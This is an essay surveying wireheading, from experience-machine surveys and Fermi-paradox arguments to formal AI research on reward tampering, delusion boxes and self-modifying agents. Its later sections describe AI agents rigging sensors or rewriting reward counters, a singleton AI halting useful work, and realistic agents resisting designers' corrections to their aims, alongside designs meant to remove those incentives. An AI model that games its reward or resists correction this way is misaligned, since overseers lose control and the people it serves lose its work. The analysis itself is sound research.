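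The super-drug spreads partly because it seems safe at first and its harm appears late. People who took it would not have understood that harm, so their acceptance would be weak evidence about whether agents who did understand it would refuse. A device that really was safe would avoid this problem, but its users would not die of overdoses, and with machines to look after them, they might not suffer much from neglecting themselves. That would leave mostly the fall in birth rates among the main routes to collapse that Turchin and Denkenberger describe.

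They think nearly everyone would sometimes feel the urge if a burst of reward were always one button-press away, much as it's hard not to eat when the fridge is full of addictive food. But they also observe that most people know about opiates and could get them, yet have no interest in starting. They expect competing pleasures to offer some protection, because most people would rather have a varied life than press a single button.

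The basic model treats each year's refusal as an independent chance event. This is reasonable for someone who declines because life happens to be going well, since anyone who lives a thousand years will probably have some decades of grief or boredom. But the model poorly describes someone who refuses on principle and doesn't reopen the question. A population could contain many people who have heard the offer a thousand times and were never close to accepting.

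Turchin and Denkenberger are more worried about a fast epidemic than about slow attrition. Societies have usually coped with new pleasures by banning them or adopting milder forms, but that takes time. Suppose one person in a million uses the super-drug, and every user recruits one more person each year. The number of users would double annually, and the whole population would be using it in about twenty years. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of willing recruits, and if 5 per cent of people would never accept the drug, they would remain non-users. But nearly everyone else could be using it within a few decades, before society had worked out how to respond.

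### Would those who accepted come back?

A person can switch off a current that stimulates their brain, but someone with edited goals may no longer want to undo the edit. In *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*, the blogger Razib Khan imagines beings that retreat into virtual worlds and keep reprogramming their goals until there is no chance that they will ever want to leave, which makes their rate of return, *r*, exactly zero.

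However, they would have to choose those edits first. Clark suggests that people who think the whole thing is a terrible idea change their minds and then approve of it. But they would have no obvious reason to make that change until after they had made it.

A gradual route seems more plausible to me than Clark's sudden one.

 

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a person who can move tiny implants within the brain and tends to move them gradually closer to the reward pathways, much as some people progress from mild drugs to stronger ones. This person might end up wireheading permanently through a series of small steps that each look harmless, without ever explicitly choosing that outcome. People who refuse a wireheading implant might still take the same steps.

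### Could it explain the silence of the sky?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked other physicists why, if intelligent aliens are common, nobody has met any. A species that spread from star to star could fill the galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox. Clark, Miller and Khan all propose that aliens don't visit or send signals because they prefer to pursue pleasure.

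The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that, since the space near us seems dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. He calls whatever makes the chance so low the Great Filter. To give an idea of its size, Hanson (2010) notes in *Beware future filters* that we can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation.

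The filter might lie in our past, if life or intelligence rarely gets started, or in our future. Clark discussed an early version of Hanson's argument in *The Great Filter* (1996), two years before he proposed the pleasure machine. He suspected then that the filter lay in the past. If it lay ahead, he thought, it was probably something nobody had imagined.

Hanson (1998), in *Re: Mind machines, a badly neglected topic?*, could imagine large fractions of a population succumbing to the pleasure machine, but found it hard to believe that this explained even a factor of ten in a filter of about 10²⁰. To account for a factor of ten, the machine would have to destroy the civilisation on nine planets in ten, so completely that no equally advanced one appeared on the same planet for at least a billion years.

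Counted in powers of ten, a factor of ten is only one-twentieth of the filter, so Hanson's bar was not especially high. But the immune 5 per cent would keep a civilisation from meeting it. Those 500 million people, roughly the world's population in 1500, would grow back to ten billion in about 300 years at 1 per cent a year. Even a much slower recovery would not help Clark's explanation. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that a thousand years, roughly the time between the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, is a short time for a civilisation that might last for millions.

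The explanation also has to hold for almost every civilisation. Suppose a hundred civilisations reached our stage of development, each had a 90 per cent chance of being lost to wireheading, and nothing else stood in their way. The chance of losing all hundred would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Wireheading could therefore explain why we see no aliens only if hardly any species escaped it, or if something else kept all but a few species from reaching our stage. Miller's hard-working survivors add to the difficulty because they would presumably colonise space eventually, and he suggests that they may already have inherited a few planets.

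Wireheads would not necessarily be quiet, either. A machine devoted to protecting its source of reward might seek a great deal of energy and a wide defensive border, and committed hedonists might colonise other planets to make room for more happy minds. The silence would then count against wireheading as much as for it. We can't determine from the silence alone which explanation is right, and Khan himself grants that the simplest is that humans are the first technological species.

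### When many and all are the same

Hanson's reply does not rule out the weaker claim that large fractions of a population might well accept wireheading. In the model with an immune 5 per cent, the other 95 per cent eventually do. That would be a disaster by most people's standards, even if the remainder rebuilt everything within a few centuries. The argument gives fair grounds for expecting many long-lived agents to accept wireheading if they remain open to temptation and rarely give it up afterwards, but much weaker grounds for expecting all of them to.

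If a single agent is in charge and takes up wireheading, no others are left to carry on its work. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, in the form of an AI that acts as a world government. Such an AI might find a way to maximise its own reward directly and stop doing useful work. They expect that the machines it controlled, including medical implants and transport, would then probably halt or malfunction. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the 37 per cent in the basic model would be the chance that this AI was still working after 1,000 years.

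A million copies of one AI system might be hardly any safer from wireheading than a single copy, because whatever tempted one would probably tempt the others. Variety protects a human population, since some people may be immune for reasons the rest don't share. Identical copies would have no immune minority, so it matters a great deal whether their annual risk is small or zero. The risk could be zero only if the agent had no motive to wirehead, however often it considered doing so.

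## Would an agent that understands the offer turn it down?

The main reason to expect refusal is that an agent decides about the implant before it has one, so it judges the offer by its current aims. By most aims, wireheading looks like failure. A doctor who wants to cure people can foresee that with the implant she would be blissfully happy and would cure nobody. Although she would be content with that once she had the implant, she has to decide while she still wants to cure people. If her aims and the facts stay the same, she has no more reason to accept the thousandth offer than the first, so her annual risk of accepting is zero.

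*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes a version of this argument by Yudkowsky. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If Gandhi knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he doesn't want people to die and the pill would make him more likely to kill them. It doesn't matter that he might later be glad he took it.

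Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, makes the same argument about machines. He argues that a powerful AI system will want to protect its utility function, because any change to it would affect everything the system did afterwards. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would spend its future working against what it used to care about. He allows a few odd exceptions. For example, an agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space, or add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter attacks.

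Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applies the argument to a chess machine whose utility function is the number of games it will ever win. The machine records its wins in a counter, which it could raise without playing. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, the machine uses its model of the world to predict what would happen if it changed itself to do this. It would spend its time adding to the counter and win no more games, so it rejects the change and works hard to prevent it. However, this depends on how the designers write the utility function. In his talk, Omohundro warns that a machine whose goal was to make the counter as large as possible would just increment it, which he compares to an alcoholic taking a drink.

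Tomasik, in an essay first written in 2014, suggests that the difference is roughly whether an agent scores an action with the utility function it has now or the one it will have afterwards. An agent that uses the later function can always rewrite it to give the highest score to whatever the agent has just done. An agent that uses its current function can't cheat so easily, because it expects that faking the maximum would make it stop trying to change the outside world, which its current function scores as very bad. Tomasik concludes that many agents would be either too stupid to work out how to wirehead or clever enough not to want to.

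He calls this speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong. His view also allows that agents of middling ability might accept the offer. Olds's rats, for example, learned what the lever did but presumably couldn't imagine a life spent pressing it.

### The delusion box

Foresight isn't enough if an agent's present aims are about the wrong thing. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), showed this with an imaginary device they call the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the world produces an observation, the box transforms it, and the agent receives only the result:

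observation received = *d*(observation produced by the world)

The agent itself writes the program *d*. At first *d* leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that always shows a won game or a perfect score.

Ring and Orseau consider four ideal agents, each of which takes the action it expects to bring the most utility. The reinforcement learner programs the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is a certain sequence of observations, and the box can produce that sequence sooner than action in the world can. The prediction-seeking agent makes the box show it observations that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, since it would learn little from observations it had written itself.

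The reinforcement learner doesn't even need to be sure that it has a box. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would give perfect reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

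*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

The more reward an agent already expects, the more confident it must be that the box exists before it will use it. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be 67 per cent confident, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91 per cent. Only an agent that expected perfect reward would never use the box.

All these agents understand what the box does and judge it by their present aims. Most of them still use it because they only want certain observations, which the box supplies. The doctor would do the same if she only wanted to see healthy people in front of her. People have some protection from this because, as Tomasik points out, they can't change their beliefs by sheer willpower. But they can change them indirectly, for example by joining a cult whose members they expect to convince them.

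Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which could in effect kill the agent. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reinforcement learner with a box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The learner already has perfect reward, and would lose it only if something replaced the learner with an agent that programmed the box differently. Unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and receive information from the world. This gives some support to Bostrom's conjecture that a powerful wirehead might devote its abilities to protecting its source of reward.

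### A thousand patients or a million on the counter

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument from present aims into a theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
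- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how a rewritten version of itself would behave.

Suppose a medical AI system has a utility function that counts the patients it cures. It can spend the year curing 1,000 patients. Alternatively, it can rewrite the counter inside its utility function to read a million whatever happens. The rewriting takes no time, but afterwards the system would have no reason to treat anyone, so assume that it would stop. The agents score the two options as follows:

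| Agent | Cure the patients | Rewrite the counter | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Rewrites the counter |
| Ignorant | 1,000 | 1,000 | Either |
| Realistic | 1,000 | 0 | Cures the patients |

The hedonistic agent values the rewritten counter at a million because that is the score its later self would give. The realistic agent values it at zero by its present function, because it foresees that its later self would cure nobody. The ignorant agent expects to cure 1,000 patients either way. It has no wish to wirehead, but it might rewrite the counter out of indifference, and then nobody would be treated.

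In symbols, an agent at time *t* adds up a score for every later step *k*. It multiplies each score by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that distant results count for less. If *h*ₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, the totals are

hedonistic: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)

realistic: Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)

The important difference is the subscript on *u*, which shows whose utility function is used to score outcomes. Utilities in the model run from 0 to 1, so the million in the example stands for 1. A hedonistic agent that gives itself 1 at every step gets a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. This is the highest total possible, so no amount of medicine could give it a reason to leave the counter unchanged.

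Of the three, only a hedonistic agent would treat the approval that Clark's self-editors feel afterwards as a reason to make the edit.

### What the theorem assumes

According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, every later version of it will do the same. Suppose the agent is considering a successor that, by that function, would act worse than the agent itself in some situation that might arise. Staying as it is would be better in that situation and no worse in any other, so the agent, which always chooses the best action, would not choose this successor. The same reasoning applies to whatever successor it does choose.

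Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that their agent still makes only essentially harmless changes to itself, however it breaks ties.

The theorem reaches a strong conclusion partly because it makes strong assumptions. The agent must start out choosing perfectly and must know what each possible change to itself would do. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. The agent might have accepted a change that makes it behave badly in a situation it was certain never to reach, and it could then behave badly if an outsider put it there.

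The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world must also be independent of any changes it makes to itself. This condition excludes cases where someone bribes the agent to change itself. Suppose a billionaire promises to pay for treating 5,000 patients if the medical system rewrites its counter. A realistic agent that believed him would accept, because 5,000 cured patients are better than 1,000 by its present aims. The system would be wireheading to get more patients cured, and it would never treat anyone again. Omohundro's vengeful agent has a similar reason to change itself, since it gains from how its rivals react.

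The theorem also doesn't cover interference with what the agent observes. In the example, the counter is part of the utility function. If it were instead a number on a hospital computer, and the agent's utility increased with that number, a realistic agent would value the rewritten counter at a million and so would rewrite it. Like the agents with the delusion box, it would still be pursuing its present aims.

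Yampolskiy suggests another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. An agent that fully understood its own design might decide that its real goal was to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easy ones. But a realistic agent has no reason to decide this. People who learn that evolution shaped them to spread their genes don't necessarily want as many children as possible. Tomasik says he doesn't care about spreading his genes for its own sake, and the medical system could take the same attitude to the purposes behind its design.

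A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function, for the same reason that it refuses to wirehead. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers have it learn better values over time by changing its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns.

### Two designs that remove the incentive

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise whatever reward it will receive, so it evaluates the future much as the hedonistic agent does. One repair is to have it predict what will happen in the world and score the prediction with the reward function it has now. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. If the agent is choosing at time *k*, the change is from

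Σ *R*(state at time *t*; reward function at time *t*)

to

Σ *R*(state at time *t*; reward function at time *k*)

They illustrate it on the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses those squares to make rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and collects everything.

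An agent that plans with its current reward function and accounts for possible changes in its aims avoids both the squares and the user, and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its present aims will govern all its later actions, even though they might change. This version has no reason to avoid the user or visit the squares. It passes the user, who corrects its reward function, and then gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

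Both versions refuse to tamper with their own reward functions, but they would respond differently if somebody else tried, and a designer has to decide which response is more dangerous. The rock collector would defend its aims against its designers as well as against a saboteur who wanted to turn it into a wirehead. The diamond gatherer is easier to correct, but it has no motive to protect its reward function from sabotage or accidents.

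Either version needs to predict the consequences of its actions and apply its reward function to them. The function must depend only on the state of the world and must not affect the world. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate. For the agent that plans for changes in its aims, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next.

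An agent that leaves its reward function intact can still feed it false information. A self-driving car, for example, might stop driving after finding a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. A car that exploited the bug would still know that it hadn't arrived, so it wouldn't be rewarded. But the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and a capable agent might find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

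To deal with false information, Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning treats reward as evidence about which utility function is the true one. The designers give the agent a list of possible utility functions and a probability for each, and the agent updates these probabilities using the rewards it receives. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading, because the agent can choose its own evidence.

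In their example, a chess agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. That report fits only the theory that losing is good, so the agent would become certain that losing was worth 1. It foresees this, so it prefers to lose.

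To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the actions that the agent may consider. For each action, the agent predicts the reward it will observe and separately calculates the reward it should expect from its list of utility functions. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. With the rigged sensor, it is certain to observe 1, but its list implies only a one-third chance of 1, so the rule excludes using it. Losing with an honest sensor is worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3. This is less than 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

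The idea is that an agent may learn from what it sees but not from its decision to look. Everitt and Hutter compare rigging the sensor to holding up a picture of milk while looking into a fridge.

They also tried the design in a toy simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states in which its sensor was accurate.

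The designers of such an agent need a list of utility functions whose probabilities match the agent's own predictions whenever its sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter can derive those probabilities if the designers know a few situations in which the sensors are certain to be accurate. They prove that the agent has no incentive to wirehead, but their proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They left open how to extend it to an agent that acts repeatedly, or to one that can also modify itself and might remove the rule.

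It's debatable whether this agent refuses to wirehead, since its designers removed tampering from the actions it can choose. In that respect it resembles the cleaning robot that can't write to its own memory. The agent that uses its current reward function is a better example of refusal, because it can consider tampering and rates it poorly.

Everitt and Hutter also point out that the list might include a utility function that values whatever reward the agent observes. This function fits every possible observation, accurate or not, so the agent could never learn that the function was wrong. They suggest that the designers might give it such a low probability that it would make no difference.

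### When pleasure is one of the aims

Nobody can give the desire for pleasure a low probability in human beings, because nearly everyone really does want to feel good. Tomasik suggests that a parent might have a utility function like this:

own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

He adds that people also care about friends and things other than happiness, such as justice, knowledge and art. He says this is why they would refuse a machine that made them believe everything was perfect. The machine would satisfy only the part of their utility function that concerns their own happiness.

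A parent who foresees that the children will suffer, cares about it, and judges the offer entirely by present aims may still have reason to accept, depending on the numbers. Suppose the parent gives each child's happiness half the weight of their own, and all three start at a happiness of 10. The weighted total is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. The implant would raise the parent's happiness to 100, but the neglected children would fall to 2 each. The total would rise by 82 to 100 + 1 + 1 = 102, so by those aims the parent should accept.

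A limit on pleasure could reverse the decision, but it would have to be low. With the children's happiness at 2, the parent gains from any implant that raises the parent's own happiness above 18. The parent might accept the implant even if extra happiness mattered less to those who already had a lot. For example, if the parent valued the logarithm of each person's happiness, going from 10 to 100 would count the same as going from 1 to 10. The parent would then gain 1 and lose about 0.7 through the children, so the parent would still accept the implant.

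The parent might also refuse if they gave more weight to their children's happiness. The loss would outweigh the gain only if the parent valued each child's happiness more than 5.6 times as much as their own. Some parents may well care that much, but few people care that much about strangers.

Even then, caring about other people's happiness gives a parent a reason to refuse only if those people would suffer. The children might lose almost nothing if machines looked after them well. If the children received implants too, the total would be 100 + 50 + 50 = 200, so an unselfish parent would have more reason to accept for the whole family than a selfish parent would have to accept alone.

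The same is true of someone who gives everyone's happiness equal weight. Such a person might refuse the implant to keep helping others, since raising a hundred people's happiness by 1 each adds more happiness than raising one person's by 90. But they would refuse only as long as others needed the help.

Aims that pleasure can't satisfy give firmer protection against accepting the offer. A parent may want to bring up the children personally, not just want them to be happy, and no amount of stimulation would achieve that. But the parent might still accept the implant if this aim were simply weighed against pleasure. If bringing up the children were worth another 50 points, the implant would still score 32 points higher. The parent would have to refuse to trade the aim for any amount of pleasure, or limit how much pleasure could ever count.

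Yampolskiy argues that someone with a goal they would never give up is essentially immune to wireheading. He gives Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples, and thinks that people who drift from one activity to another are at greater risk. These examples are anecdotes, and neither person ever had the chance to refuse a perfect implant. But he is probably right that commitment is a matter of degree, so many people would accept a strong enough offer.

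### Knowing better and accepting anyway

The agents discussed so far all do what they judge best. The theorem doesn't apply to someone like the woman with the thalamic electrode, who kept using it against her own judgement.

People act like this partly because they give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Yampolskiy mentions hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A simple form divides the value by one plus the number of days until the reward.

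Suppose a woman can spend an evening with the implant, which is worth 50 to her, or work on something that will be worth 100 when she finishes it three days later. She discounts each reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of days until she gets it. Ten days before that evening, the implant is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the work is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she sincerely plans to refuse the implant. When the evening comes, the implant is worth 50 and the work only 100/4, or 25, so she accepts.

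This can't happen to the agents in the theorem, because they discount every step of delay by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9 per day, the finished work is worth about 1.5 times as much as the implant, whichever day the agent compares them. Even a perfect understanding of the offer in advance wouldn't be enough for the woman unless she could also bind her later self.

An artificial agent need not share this weakness, though it might have others. Whether trained AI systems pursue reward at all is a separate, empirical question. Greater intelligence alone may not remove the weakness. Yampolskiy cites research finding that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. This is weak evidence about lasting use, since most people who experiment don't become dependent, but it does count against the idea that agents will refuse the offer simply because they are intelligent.

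### Mistakes

An agent could also become a wirehead by accident. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but Yampolskiy objects that a real agent would have to work that out and might get it wrong. A superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, so he concludes that even if it judged changes to its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, it would go astray as soon as somebody turned it on.

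This is too pessimistic. Very few of those decisions would be about changing the machine's own aims, and it could reject any change it didn't fully understand. The machine might lose a lot by wrongly rejecting a good change, but that wouldn't make it a wirehead.

Still, the risk of error adds up if an agent keeps improving itself. If each change it accepts has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its aims, it has about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding corruption over 69 changes and less than a 1 per cent chance over 500. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its aims intact through a million changes, it would need an error rate of about one in ten million per change.

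*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies what happens to the 2016 theorem when agents don't always choose the best action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world, or discount the future at the wrong rate. In the last three cases, the harm doesn't grow over time. But when an agent doesn't always choose the best action, the harm may grow exponentially, and an agent that started with good aims can gradually lose them. This is probably because such an agent may choose a successor that chooses worse, which then picks an even worse successor.

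Most corrupted aims would have nothing to do with wireheading. A random error in the medical system's utility function would be more likely to make it want something odd than a high number on its counter. But the change from valuing cured patients to valuing the counter might be quite small, and it would be hard to notice while the counter still matched the number of patients cured. After that change, the argument from present aims would favor wireheading. The system would judge the next chance to rewrite the counter by its new aims and accept, and it would resist anyone who tried to restore the old ones.

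## Would people choose the machine, and could argument change their minds?

Nobody can buy the implant yet, so the best evidence about who would accept it comes from asking people about an imaginary machine. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described this machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or doing anything else you like. Practical Ethics' *The Experience Machine* quotes the passage in which he says you would be floating in a tank the whole time.

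Nozick added conditions to exclude side issues. You choose your experiences in advance, but once connected you forget choosing them and believe everything is real. Other people can connect too, so nobody outside needs you. In the 1974 version, you come out every two years to choose again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers Nozick's 1989 version, in which you connect for life. In one survey using the 1974 version, 9 per cent of those who refused said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

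Nozick's target is the view that nothing affects how well a life goes for someone except how it feels from the inside. Hedonism about welfare is the best-known form of it. The argument runs:

1. If only experiences mattered, a life in the machine would be better for you than an ordinary life outside it.
2. A life in the machine would not be better for you.
3. Therefore, something besides experience matters.

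The first premise follows almost directly from the conditions. The usual evidence for the second, that most people wouldn't connect to the machine, is weaker than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that everyone ought to. A more modest inference is that so many people care about reality because it really is valuable. In *Experience Machine* (2016), Bramble suggests that Nozick expected readers simply to see, on reflection, that a good life includes some connection with reality.

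How firmly people would hold to the second premise when offered the machine is a better guide to what they will do than whether the conclusion is true. Nozick thought they had good reasons to hold to it. According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, he believed that we want the experience of doing things only because we first want to do them, and that a simulation would limit us to what humans have created.

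### The machine and the button

The machine would give people false beliefs, while the implant could make them feel pleasure whatever they believed. A doctor in the machine would believe, wrongly, that she was curing patients, and her pleasure would fit that belief. With the implant, she could feel wonderful even while knowing that her patients were untreated.

The usual objection to the machine, that life in it is an illusion, is therefore no reason to refuse the implant. But the machine also provides a varied life with apparent friends and work, and someone who would accept that might find a single unvarying pleasure repellent. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, considers a device closer to the implant and asks whether it would be suicide or nirvana. Answers about Nozick's machine are only indirect evidence about the implant, and they could overstate or understate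 how many people would accept it.

### What people say they would do

Dan Weijers reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students preferred reality when given Nozick's 1974 story. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 13 per cent of 1,642 professional philosophers said they would enter the machine or leaned towards it, and 77 per cent said they would not.

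About a third of the students who refused gave reasons that Nozick's conditions rule out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. If a long safety record persuaded all of them, acceptance would rise from 16 per cent to about 45 per cent. That is an upper limit, because people often refuse first and find a reason afterwards, and would probably find another if the first no longer applied.

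Other researchers changed the story to find out what people were refusing. In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students whether they would leave the machine. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and the rest that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

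Weijers asked students to decide for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine and had enjoyed that half more. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered some people a pill instead of the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, put a tidied-up version of Nozick's question to American adults online. He told a second group that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, so the participants would never meet them again but could have simulated copies of them.

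| Question | Study | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Would you connect? | Weijers, 79 students | 16% |
| Would you stay connected, knowing nothing about your real life? | De Brigard, 24 students | 46% |
| Would you stay if you were really a rich artist? | De Brigard, 24 students | 50% |
| Would you stay if you were really a prisoner? | De Brigard, 24 students | 88% |
| Should the stranger connect for good? | Weijers, 77 students | 55% |
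| Would you connect to a machine? | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Would you take a pill with a similar effect? | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Is connecting best for you? | Weijers, 140 US adults | 42% |
| Is it best for you if family and friends have already gone? | Weijers, 101 US adults | 68% |

About half of the people asked said they would take the pill, and this result bears most directly on the implant. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so those who take it still live among real people and know what is happening around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason not to compare the pill with Nozick's machine, since the choice is now between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. That is a fair point about Nozick's argument, but the implant would present nearly the same choice as the pill.

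### Attachment to the life one has

Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, best explains why people refuse the machine. De Brigard reached a similar view. If people simply preferred reality, most should want to leave a machine they were already in, but only about half of De Brigard's students wanted to leave when he told them nothing about the life outside.

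With 24 students in each group, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The bias also explains less of Weijers's results than it first seems to. Acceptance among his students rose by 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the version about a stranger. Removing distractions from the story added 16 points, having people choose for a stranger added 12, and making the stranger's past half real and half simulated added only the last 12.

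In an experiment reported in *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), people were most often more cautious about risk when choosing for a stranger than when choosing for themselves. But they were also more impatient, which could favour a machine that delivers its pleasures at once.

Basil Smith proposed a rival explanation in 2011. Someone who leaves a machine after a lifetime loses everyone they know, and it isn't irrational to mind that. Weijers's American surveys support him, since the share who thought connecting was best rose by 26 percentage points when family and friends were already out of reach. Weijers concluded in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) that reality matters less to people than their relationships do, even if the relationships continue only in simulation.

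If Smith is right, one person's refusal depends partly on other people's. Suppose acceptance rises in a straight line from 42 per cent, when nobody's friends have gone, to 68 per cent, when everybody's have. If a share *a* of the population has already accepted, the share willing to accept is

0.42 + 0.26*a*

The two shares are equal when *a* is 0.42/0.74, or about 57 per cent. Departing friends would therefore draw in another 15 per cent of the population before the process stopped. The straight line is a guess, since Weijers measured only its two ends. He also asked people to ignore how their choice would affect anyone else, which real parents would find difficult. Still, about a third of his respondents thought it best to stay in reality even after everyone they loved had left it.

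An experiment with real money gives better evidence that people value more than what they experience. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2023), participants chose between two sets of books for a man called Alex. One set had handwritten notes from the authors, and the other had fake notes that nobody, including Alex, could tell from the real ones. Alex preferred the real notes, but in some cases he would never learn which he had received. Participants could make sure he got the real notes by giving up part of a cash bonus meant for him.

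In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22 per cent as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 per cent as depending on both his beliefs and the facts. So about seven in ten thought it could be worth paying for something Alex would never notice. Status quo bias can't easily explain this, because Alex started with neither set of books. But participants could give up at most $50 of another person's bonus, which is far less than a lifetime of bliss.

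### People who grow up with it

Smith also objected that people who fill in a questionnaire aren't facing the machine, so they don't have the feelings it would arouse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, because people judge what is valuable better when they are calm. It concedes that the answers don't show what people would do in front of a real machine, which seriously limits their use in predicting whether populations would refuse.

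A person's judgement may also change with experience. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people had to sample fictitious goods to learn how much they liked them. They learned most but not all of their preferences, and reversed some of their choices, mainly early on. Nobody has sampled Nozick's machine or a perfect implant. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) argues that people may have no settled preferences about experiences unlike any they have had. If so, people surveyed today are giving a first guess, and they might overestimate or underestimate how much they would want the machine or implant.

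The reversed scenario gives a crude idea of how a generation that grew up connected might choose. Suppose everyone falls into one of three groups: people who choose reality wherever they start, people who choose the machine wherever they start, and people who keep whatever they already have. In Weijers's test of Nozick's story, 84 per cent chose reality, compared with 54 per cent in De Brigard's version with no details about life outside. The 30-point difference would be the share of people who keep what they have. In another of De Brigard's versions, which stressed how unfamiliar real life would be, only 41 per cent chose reality, which raises the difference to 43 points.

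On these figures, between 46 and 59 per cent of people who grew up in the machine would stay there, compared with 16 per cent who would enter it from outside. The comparison mixes different students and stories. It also probably understates how many would stay, because De Brigard's students had no reason to think the machine was more pleasant than life outside. Even so, at least a large minority would leave the only life they had known, with no stated benefit except that life outside was real.

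People could become familiar with simulated experiences well before anyone is born into a machine. De Brigard returned to the subject in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), with the example of Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. *New XRA Survey Finds One in Five Teens Own a Virtual Reality* (2025), from the XR Association, which represents the industry, reports that most of the 600 teenagers surveyed were growing more enthusiastic about immersive technology. Users can disconnect in both cases, so neither example comes close to permanent connection.

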